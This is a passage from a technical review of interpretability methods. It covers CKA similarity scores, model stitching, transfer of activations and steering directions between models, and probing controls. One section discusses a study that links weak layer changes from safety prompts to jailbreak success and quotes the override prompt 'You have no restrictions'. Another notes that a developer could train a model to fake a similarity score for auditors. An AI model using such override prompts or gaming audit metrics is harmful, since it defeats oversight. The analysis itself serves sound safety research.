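All three measures succeeded in the third row. The models there had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words without one sentence implying the other. Ding and colleagues recorded activations only on ordinary pairs, yet the geometry still gave some indication of which models would fail on the others. No measure was much use in the last three rows, perhaps partly because the accuracies varied less there.

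CKA can also be high between a trained network and an untrained one. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared an image classifier trained normally, one trained to memorize random labels, and one with random, untrained weights. In the early layers, the normal network had fairly high CKA with both others. But its filters looked nothing like theirs, and probes confirmed that the three networks' features were not equally useful.

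### When CKA falls and function is intact

Davari and colleagues also worked out exactly how CKA responds when some of the activations shift together. Take a centered activation matrix X with one row per input. Leave a subset S of the rows where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction v. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered activations approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

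- ρ is the share of inputs left in place. If half of them stay, the first factor is 1, and if very few stay, it is close to 0.
- The second factor compares the center of the unmoved group with the spread of the whole set. In the numerator is the squared distance from the overall center to the center of S, and in the denominator is the average squared distance from the overall center to an activation x. If S is a large random sample, its center is close to the overall center and the factor is tiny.
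- D is the participation ratio, (sum of λᵢ)² / (sum of λᵢ²), which estimates how many directions the activations effectively occupy. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and the number of neurons if the variance is the same along every direction. Trained networks usually have a D far below their number of neurons, so √D does little to offset the other two factors.

The limit takes this form because, when c is large, the altered table of dot products depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. CKA then measures how much of the original geometry the split between moved and unmoved inputs accounts for.

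The limit does not depend on the direction v, so the theorem holds even when the next layer's weights are perpendicular to v and the shift changes no output. It also holds when the shift makes the task easier. In the two-unit layer, for example, moving the vehicles further and further from the animals along unit 1 lowers CKA to 0.11, while the readout classifies every input as before.

S can contain a single input, because after centering, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25, and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the center, the limit of the CKA score is about 5/10,000, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have kept their positions relative to one another.

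Davari and colleagues tried both kinds of shift on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images, fitted linear boundaries between the classes, and moved one class's activations in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA quickly dropped toward 0, although the same linear classifier sorted both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

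They imposed those shifts by hand. In a further experiment they let training find its own way to change the score. A CKA map is a grid with the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often read conclusions about architectures off such maps. Davari and colleagues retrained a network with two objectives, to keep its original outputs and to match a CKA map of their choice:

| Target for the CKA map | Test accuracy |
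|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, at accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In wide networks, they could erase the block pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of excess width. They found that the retrained network had made all its layers similar by pushing part of one class far from everything else, much as in the theorem, although the objective did not specify this.

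The experiment shows that a CKA map puts little constraint on how well a network performs. Equal accuracy is a loose standard, though, because two networks can both score 85% and misclassify different images. The retraining also changed the weights, so the later layers could adapt to the new geometry. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one set of weights can have any CKA map.

Low scores also occur between good networks that have not been modified. Shkolnikov (2026) trained probes on image encoders to estimate the joint angles of a hand. Across 28 pairs of encoders, CKA had no detectable relation to the difference in the probes' accuracy (rank correlation 0.03). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.41, but their probes explained almost the same share of the variance in the angles (0.559 and 0.551). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88, but the gap between their probes was four times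 as large. Shkolnikov suggests that many different geometries can support these predictions because the probes predict only five numbers from about a thousand.

### Judging by probes or by ablation

The drop from 80% to 63% in BERT was in a probe's accuracy. It measures how much decodable information CKA missed. Ding and colleagues did not run the truncated activations through the rest of BERT, so the deleted components might have mattered a great deal to BERT's own predictions, or hardly at all.

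Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units thought to carry information. They then compared each similarity metric's response to the ablation with the change in what a linear decoder could extract from the layer and with the change in the network's own performance.

Every metric Hayne and colleagues tested was more sensitive to the change in decodable features than to the change in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than methods based on regularized CCA, but their advantage was smaller when performance was the criterion.

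This fits the proof by Harvey and colleagues that linear CKA averages over fitted decoders. Such decoders can adapt to whatever remains after an ablation, but the network's own later layers can't. A comparison that uses only probes will therefore tend to overstate how well CKA tracks what the network does.

### The same score with a different organization

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how a network divides its work among neurons and checked whether the standard similarity scores changed too. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with 20 random seeds for each of two training objectives. With the ordinary objective, most neurons responded in graded ways to several digits. The other objective had an extra term that pulled together the responses of neurons with the same preferred digit, which turned hidden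 neurons into digit specialists. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

CKA averaged 0.976 both between the specialist and ordinary networks and among the ordinary networks themselves. Scores based on RSA and Procrustes didn't differ significantly either. Bertram and colleagues propose a different measure, which treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and compares the distances between neurons instead of the distances between inputs. By this measure, similarity fell from 0.958 among the ordinary networks to 0.502 between the specialist and ordinary ones.

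Gradient-based estimates of each neuron's contribution also indicated that the sets of neurons used for different digits overlapped less in the specialist networks. In one layer, the tendency of connections to join neurons with the same preferred digit rose from 0.277 to 0.501. On heavily blurred digits, the specialist networks averaged 28.2% accuracy and the ordinary ones 31.8%.

How much this counts against CKA depends on what the score is used for. CKA doesn't change when the activations are rotated, and a rotation can turn specialized neurons into generalists without losing information, so the score was never designed to detect how functions are divided among neurons. The difference on blurred digits is a stronger objection because it concerns behavior, but it is small. The evidence about internal pathways comes from gradients and weights, and Bertram and colleagues did not confirm it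 with ablations. They also don't claim that their own measure identifies causal circuits. They present their results as limiting what can be inferred from similarity scores, but still regard the scores as informative about how well information can be read out from a population of neurons.

A small share of the neurons can account for a high CKA score. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, CKA between a random 5% of the neurons and the full population was close to its maximum. A high score is therefore weak evidence about what the other 95% are doing.

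The choice of inputs can raise a score in a similar way. According to *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), a workshop paper whose results won both tracks of a challenge on representational alignment, CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and agreement about categories dominates when the inputs span many categories. Two networks can therefore score high just because both put dogs near dogs and cars near cars, as any competent classifier does.

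Suppose two networks each have the one large component and ninety small ones from the earlier example. In both, the large component separates dogs from cars, but the small ones arrange the individual images in unrelated ways. The CKA between the networks is then 100/100.9, or about 0.99, even though their representations share only the distinction between dogs and cars. If we keep only the dogs, the large component no longer varies and CKA falls to 0.

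*Dogs aren't Cars* reports both halves of this pattern in real image models. On varied images, the lowest-capacity models tested aligned most closely, which the paper attributes to their having little room for anything beyond the categories. When the images were all of dog breeds, the architectures disagreed in ways that the category structure had hidden.

### Patching the layers that CKA picks out

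One direct way to check a similarity score is to intervene on the parts of the network it identifies. Usama and Chang (2026) did this in *The System Prompt Illusion*, using 17 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they computed the CKA between a model's activations on a query with and without a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message), and averaged it over 100 queries. They counted a layer as affected if its CKA was below 0.95.

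Then they ran each model with the system prompt and overwrote some of its activations with those from the run without it. They patched either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest. They used ten coding queries per model and measured how much each patch changed the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if patching the low-CKA layers changed this share by at least 0.01 more than patching the high-CKA layers.

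Sixteen of the 17 models passed. In the three largest, patching the low-CKA layers changed the share by more than 0.42, while patching the high-CKA layers changed it by less than 0.03. Only SmolLM2-1.7B failed, because just one of its 24 layers was affected and the two groups of layers therefore hardly differed.

CKA also tracked behavior across models. Usama and Chang measured how much the wording of a model's answers varied across system prompts, and compared this with the share of its layers that the prompts affected. The rank correlation was 0.76, and still 0.65 without prompts about formatting, which change the wording of an answer almost by definition.

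This is the best evidence here that CKA can locate layers that matter, and it comes from interventions. But a low CKA means that the activations with and without the prompt differ a lot, so patching a low-CKA layer usually changes the activations more than patching a high-CKA one. In Usama and Chang's data, the score and the size of this difference had a rank correlation between 0.71 and 0.95 within each of the 14 smaller models. They did not include a control patch of matched size, so patching the low-CKA layers may have had more effect only because it changed the activations more. The test was also narrow, with ten queries and one crude measure of code-like output.

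Usama and Chang's conclusion about safety is less secure. Prompts that gave the model a persona affected about 50% of layers on average. Safety instructions affected 7.3%, hardly more than the 4.9% for near-empty prompts. Yet in the 14 smaller models, a probe could identify the prompt's category at every layer with at least 85% accuracy. They infer that models represent safety instructions without being deeply affected by them, and suggest that this is why jailbreaks keep working.

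A high CKA doesn't support that inference. In this study, each row of the activation matrix is one token's activation, and centering subtracts the average over tokens. If a safety prompt added the same vector to every token's activation, CKA at that layer would therefore be exactly 1. Steering adds a vector in this way, and steering along a refusal direction can strongly increase refusals. So a prompt could greatly change what a model refuses without lowering the score. The patching experiment doesn't settle whether this happens, because it measured code, not refusals.

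The CKA profiles for safety prompts and the instruction "You have no restrictions" had an average correlation of 0.997 across layers. Usama and Chang interpret this as a sign that both engage the same pathways, but a profile records only how much each layer changed. Two prompts that pushed the activations in opposite directions by the same amount could produce the same profile and opposite behavior.

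Procrustes distance would not have helped, because it also uses centered activations. In this study its correlation with CKA was 0.99. Harvey and colleagues offer a possible reason for this agreement. They proved that when the participation ratio is low, fitted decoders that agree on average guarantee a small Procrustes distance, which limits how much the two measures can differ.

### What the scores are good for

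CKA and Procrustes still have a reasonable claim to be the best of the common measures. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 image models on 20 datasets, which ranged from silhouettes of familiar objects to new tasks such as telling flowers apart. For each pair of models, they computed both the similarity of the activations and the similarity of the decisions, including which images each model got wrong and which classes it confused. They then checked how well the two kinds of similarity agreed across pairs:

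| Measure | Average correlation with similarity of behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (regression from one model's activations to the other's) | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues say the pattern arises because Procrustes, CKA and RSA preserve the overall shape of the activations. Regression is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's, which makes the two networks look more alike than they behave.

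These correlations are higher than most of those Ding and colleagues found with models' own accuracy, partly because of the study's design. Bo and colleagues took each model's decisions from linear readouts they trained on its activations, so "behavior" again means what a fitted decoder can extract. This matters less than it would in a middle layer, because they mostly used the layer just before the output, which is also the input to a linear classifier in the original networks. The pool also included untrained models, which are easy to distinguish from trained ones using either kind of similarity. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested coarse distinctions like this one and didn't explore finer ones, such as differences in initialization. Checking whether fine-tuning has altered one dangerous behavior would require detecting a much finer difference than those they tested.

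The evidence slightly favors Procrustes over CKA. Procrustes did much better when Ding and colleagues deleted components, somewhat better in their test on misleading sentence pairs, and slightly better in the comparison with behavior. CKA was slightly better at matching layers by depth. Almudévar and Ortega add a theoretical reason to trust Procrustes. They proved that measures based on reconstructing one layer from another, including Procrustes, can be interpreted in terms of usable information.

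The best-supported use of CKA is matching layers. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to networks for that purpose, and in BERT it located corresponding layers across seeds better than competing measures. CKA also takes little compute, which makes it useful for deciding where to intervene. An 80-layer model has far too many combinations to patch them all, and the system-prompt results suggest that low-CKA layers are a sensible place to start, as long as one doesn't assume that high-CKA layers are irrelevant.

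A low CKA score between two models trained in the same way is a reason to investigate, starting with whether a few inputs caused it. A researcher can check this by removing the most extreme activations and recomputing the score. A high score is more informative when the inputs vary in the respect being studied. For example, a researcher can learn more about how two models treat harmful requests from a set of harmful requests that differ only in detail than from a mixture of harmful requests and cooking questions. The score between two training runs of the same model with different seeds is a useful baseline, since 0.95 may be high for one layer and low for another.

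Davari and colleagues did not want their results to discredit CKA, and they note that many applications may never encounter the shifts they studied. They advise more caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with downloaded pretrained models. If an auditor finds a CKA of 0.98 between such a model and a trusted one, the developer may have trained for that score, just as Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce a CKA map shaped like a carrot.

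## Do similar representations in two models do the same work?

Studying a network's internals takes a lot of work, but if different models represent the world in the same way, a finding about one may carry over to others. For example, a direction that increases refusals in one model might, after some translation, do the same in another. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024, gives a reason to expect such similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) describe it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* as the idea that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between text and image models, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, text and images are shadows of the same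 world.

The apparent strength of the convergence depends on the measure. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better models tend to be more alike only under nearest-neighbor overlap, which checks whether each input has the same closest neighbors in both models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that model size and how researchers combine layers can inflate raw scores. After correction, it finds that the relations among inputs still converge, but the convergence is weaker on measures that require closer agreement on exact distances.

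Even if two models' representations had exactly the same geometry, a finding about one might not hold for the other. Swapping the two units of the toy layer left CKA at 1 but made the output wrong, because the readout stayed the same. A more direct test is to put one model's activations into the other and see whether the second model can use them.

### Stitching two networks together

In model stitching, an experimenter runs an input through the first layers of network A, translates the resulting activation with a small map S, and lets the later layers of network B finish the computation:

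output = T_B(S(R_A(x)))

R_A is A's layers up to the cut, and T_B is B's layers after it. Both stay frozen, and the experimenter fits only S, usually a linear map plus an offset. This is an intervention on B because a translated activation from A replaces the one B would have computed. If the stitched network is as accurate as B, B's later layers can perform the task using A's translated activations.

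Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, fitted S in two ways. Direct matching chooses the S that brings A's activations closest to B's in squared error. Task-loss matching ignores that distance and trains S on the stitched network's output. The two models were image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. With task-loss matching, ResNet-20, a common architecture, lost almost no accuracy at most cuts and kept 80% of its accuracy at the worst one. Direct matching worked fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others, so a small average distance between activations did not ensure that the later layers could use them.

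CKA was a poor guide to how well a stitch worked. When Csiszárik and colleagues initialized a stitch by direct matching and then trained it on the task loss, the CKA between the translated activations and B's own fell while the stitched network improved. They also stitched a trained network to itself and penalized CKA while training the stitch. CKA dropped below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy, whereas stitches between separate ResNets averaged 0.92. Because the penalty forced that drop, this experiment shows only that a good stitch can have a low CKA.

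A good stitch can also join networks that work differently. Suppose network A recognizes stop signs by their red color, network B recognizes them by their eight sides, and every stop sign in the data has both. A stitch can turn A's signal for red into B's signal for eight sides, and the stitched network will classify every image correctly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites real cases of successful stitching between networks trained to use different visual cues.

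Their stricter test first generates, for each training image, a synthetic image that A's early layers represent almost identically. They train the stitch on the synthetic images to reproduce B's own responses to them, then test it on ordinary images. In the example, the synthetic image might be a red blur. B detects no octagon in it, so the stitch learns not to translate red into "stop sign", and it fails on real photographs. By this test, ordinary image classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial attacks were less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also finds drawbacks in purely functional measures, and recommends stitching by direct matching as a compromise.

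### Sixteen models on 800 problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models that represent problems alike also reason alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 200 problems each in mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions. The main results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. For each pair, they computed the CKA between the two models' activations at the last token of each problem.

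They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. CKA was also higher on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved (0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). Adding the two largest models barely changed this second pattern.

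Next, Usama and Chang trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, and applied it to another model. The transferred probes' predictions were correct 66% of the time. But ablating the directions most predictive of correctness changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. They conclude that models share constraints on how they process inputs but not strategies for reasoning, and that most of their similarity plays no causal role in generating answers.

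The ablation results don't support that last claim. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probes were only about three percentage points more accurate. If the directions carry so little information about correctness, deleting them should change few answers. A model can also answer correctly without representing that its answer will be correct. The experiment removed only the directions related to correctness, so it doesn't show what the rest of the shared representation does.

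The numbers are also small. The 1.5% comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, so it represents about one answer out of at most 70. The 5.5% is more reliable because it draws on 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. But Usama and Chang don't compare it with the effect of removing random directions, so even this small effect may not be specific to correctness.

The finding about hard problems holds on average but varies by domain. The gap was clear in science and common misconceptions but only 0.007 in commonsense. In mathematics it was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

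If models diverge in their later layers, findings about how one model produces answers will be hard to transfer to another, but the evidence for this divergence is mixed. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.274 for the layers after the decision point, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they give for deep layers elsewhere in the same study. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models using activations for individual words, averaged over many contexts. At 87% of the models' depth, a version of CKA averaged 0.76 between families. Late layers may represent common words similarly but the next step in a problem differently, though a difference in method could also explain the discrepancy.

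Usama and Chang also found greater similarity between untrained models than between trained ones, both in CKA (0.864 versus 0.612) and in their nearest-neighbor measure (0.592 versus 0.435). They infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger reversal in CKA between two differently designed models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA between their middle layers was about 0.81 when the models were untrained and 0.01 when they were trained. But nearest-neighbor overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the disagreement to a few very large activation dimensions in trained networks, which dominate CKA but have less influence on rank-based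 measures such as nearest-neighbor overlap. It therefore remains unclear whether training makes language models more alike, and a CKA of 0.875 isn't enough to show that it does, because untrained models can score nearly as high.

### Moving a state from one model to another

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested whether one language model could use another's intermediate activations. The sender was Pythia-160M and the receiver was Pythia-410M, two small models with the same tokenizer. They scaled the receiver's activations to length 1, then trained a linear map to predict them from the sender's. The map fitted well, with predictions that had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the receiver's activations and accounted for 88% of their variance (R² = 0.88). They then inserted the predicted activations into the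 receiver while it answered 396 questions that required combining several facts from a text.

| What the receiver worked with | Responses containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The full text and question, with no insertion | 8.8% |
| The question and a message written by the sender | 8.3% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Translated activations, added weakly to its own | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
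| The same, rescaled to the receiver's normal length | 0.8% |
| Random vectors of normal length in place of its own | 0.0% |

We can conclude little from the lack of improvement under weak addition. The receiver had already read the full text, the sender was a smaller model that may have had nothing useful to contribute, and a written message didn't help either. Perhaps neither model was good enough at the task for any form of communication to matter.

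The damage from replacement is more informative. Reinserting the receiver's own activations changed nothing, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the damage. The translated vectors were far too short, with an average length of 0.85 against a normal 68.7, but correcting the length barely reduced the damage. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error nearly a quarter as long as the activation. An R² of 0.88 also doesn't guarantee that the translation preserved the part of the activation that affects the output. In the toy layer, unit 2 accounted for 90% of the variance but contributed nothing to the output.

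Cárdenas Piepereit ran a similar test on larger models and fixed the criterion for success in advance. A small neural network learned to translate middle-layer activations from one model to another, the receiver. The test used 20 held-out questions. In three pairs of models, the translated activation was closest to the receiver's own activation for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With FLAN-T5 as the receiver, the translation did no better than chance.

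For each of the three successful pairs, Cárdenas Piepereit next gave the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its activation at the last token with the translated state. He then checked whether the text it generated was closest, in the receiver's own representation, to the question he had given the sender. As a control, he inserted the state for a different question.

| Sender and receiver | Matches with the right state | Matches with the wrong state |
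|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials, so the positive result is seven matches against none. It just passed the significance threshold (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). The 30 trials were ten questions repeated with three random seeds, and repeats of one question are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies. The transferred content was closer to a topic than to a specific thought. For example, when the sender had read a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

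The two failures are notable because Mistral did as well as Phi-3 when the task was only to match activations. Picking the right question out of 20 requires much less precision than supplying a state from which later layers can continue. The models also differed in size and instruction tuning, and the study can't show which difference mattered.

### Similar streams within one model

Transfers between models can fail because the translation is poor. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, avoided translation by studying four parallel residual streams within one language model of 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero, then restored one of them with its original activations. The recovery score is the share of the damage that this repaired:

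recovery = 1 − (damage with one stream restored / damage with both ablated)

Damage here is the KL divergence between the normal and altered predictions. Streams 1 and 3 had similar representations according to CKA, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82.4% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired only 66.6%. The difference was smaller for streams 0 and 2, which repaired 80.6% and 74.8%.

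Peng and colleagues conclude that similar streams need not be interchangeable, but they never tested this by replacing one stream's activations with another's. Streams 1 and 3 could hold the same information, while later layers rely more on stream 3. Either way, CKA did not detect a difference in how much the model depended on each stream.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped values between runs on the same mathematics problem in different languages. They trained an ordinary SAE and a second one that was trained to give the same problem similar features in every language. The second SAE raised the CKA between languages at nearly every layer. In two Qwen models, swapping shared features did less damage per feature with the second SAE than with the ordinary one at all 25 layers tested. In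 Gemma, CKA also rose, but swapping did more damage at all 16 layers tested.

### Directions that transfer

Directions for general concepts have transferred more successfully. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between the activations on neutral text of three models from different families (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They then used the maps to transfer probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

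The two kinds of direction need different translations. Suppose model B is a copy of model A in which one unit's activations are three times as large. A push of 1 along that unit in A corresponds to a push of 3 in B, but a probe weight of 1 in A corresponds to a weight of ⅓ in B, because the probe must give the same score. In general, a steering direction goes through the map from A to B. A probe w uses the reverse map M, which predicts A's activations from B's:

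w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + a constant

so the probe for B is Mᵀw.

The transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance in all 12 combinations of concept, source and target. Transferred steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and retained less than the probes did in 11 of the 12 combinations. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand, mostly because steering retained an intermediate share of its effect. The target probes were also close to perfect, which compresses differences between them. Probes still transferred better than steering directions in nine combinations on a scale that corrects for this. Being able to read a concept in a second model is therefore somewhat weak evidence that steering will transfer equally well.

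Murphy and Brostow built the receiving model's later layers into the comparison. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀu

Here u is the vector the model uses at the end to score the word, and J measures how much each number in the final activation changes, on average over many texts, when a number at this layer changes. In the two-unit toy network, v for the single output is (1, 0), no matter how much unit 2 varies. Unlike CKA, this calculation includes the readout weights.

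One study fitted a rotation between two models' word directions using 6,000 words, then steered the second model with rotated directions for 300 other words. Steering toward one word also changes the probabilities of related words, so the study compared the full pattern of side effects with the pattern produced by the second model's own direction. Across 56 ordered pairs of language models, the average correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map did slightly better (0.85 and 0.78), and a rotation fitted to mismatched words gave no positive correlation. Rotations fitted to ordinary activations also transferred well (0.81), so the fit between language models didn't need to account for the later layers.

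Murphy and Brostow took directions for objects from language models and added them to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, in its representation of one half of a picture of two dogs. In 92% of tests, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half only. Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so they also tested image classifiers that had never seen text. All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed some transfer both ways, but the transferred directions had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the effect on the classifiers was shared with closely related categories.

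Vision models trained without labels or text were an exception. Their activations resembled those of language models, but their output-based directions did not, even after Murphy and Brostow added a classifier on top. Similar activations did not mean that changing them would have similar effects.

Other studies report partial success. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) finds that steering vectors keep much of their effect when a Procrustes rotation maps them into a Llama model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions that control which language a model uses between two sizes of Gemma-2. Directions for languages common in the training data transferred better. In one test with Bulgarian, the smaller model's own direction worked 31% of the time and the transferred one worked 1% of the time. Results for Czech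 were only slightly better.

Success rates for transferred steering also need to be compared with a baseline. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal in which transferred steering succeeded 71.0% of the time across 20 ordered pairs of models, against a baseline of 65.7%. Steering with the receiving models' own directions succeeded 68.0% of the time, and the difference between this and transferred steering was not statistically significant.

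Whether a transfer works likely depends on how the experimenters used the translated vector. A closer fit between activations doesn't explain the difference, since Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an R² of only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, far below the 0.88 in the Pythia experiment. Steering adds the translated vector to the receiver's own state. If the vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal direction, half of its length still lies along that direction. Replacement discards the receiver's state, so the later layers have to work with every error in the translation.

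How well a representation transfers also depends on its content. A sentiment direction is averaged over many texts, which removes most of the details specific to any one text, but an intermediate state for a particular question has to preserve those details. The map must also have learned the relevant directions, which may be why rare languages transferred poorly.

These explanations are tentative because no study has varied one factor at a time on a task where the receiving model had clear room to improve. Someone reusing a refusal direction in a new model can reasonably try a linear map, but would need to compare the mapped direction's effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

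## If a probe can read something, does the network use it?

There are three ways for a probe to read a property accurately when the network makes no use of it:

- The probe learned the task itself. With enough capacity and labeled examples, a probe can memorize which label goes with which word, so the activation only has to identify the word.
- The probe reads a correlate. If the true statements in the training data are also the more predictable ones, a detector of predictable text will pass for a detector of truth.
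- Later layers ignore what the probe reads. Unit 2 of the toy layer encodes a distinction perfectly, but its output weight is zero.

Better-designed probing experiments can expose memorization and some correlates. To find out whether later layers ignore something, researchers have to change it.

### Probes that learn the task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check, called a control task. Its main example was tagging words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to learn them word by word. The table shows accuracy on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

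| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are similarly accurate on the real tags, but the largest one learned randomly assigned tags almost as well. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read from it.

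Success on random tags therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as an objection to control tasks. Its probing method learned 74% of the random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are useful as a warning about memorization, but they are a poor basis for ranking very different kinds of probe.

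### Correlates and leftovers

Researchers can adapt control tasks to test whether a probe relies on a correlate they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

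A correlate that nobody has thought of is harder to rule out. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined whether probes for truth might instead be reading how probable the text is. Among statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", LLaMA-2-70B tended to assign higher probability to the true ones (correlation 0.85). Adding "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark then trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that stated no facts. On Spanish–English translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, these probes separated true from false statements accurately enough to be mistaken for truth probes, but they did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

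Information can also be left over from earlier training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help. Yet probes could tell past from present in the networks' sentence representations with 78% to 83% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), about as well as when the training data included both tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the probes reached only 60% to 63%. This shows that networks keep information their task doesn't require, but it doesn't quite show that they ignore it.

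### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test: remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Deleting one probe's directions may leave copies, so they used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that the probe's directions are gone.
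3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the altered activations to the rest of the model. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. To check whether the removal had also damaged other information, they gave the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could account for the earlier drop.

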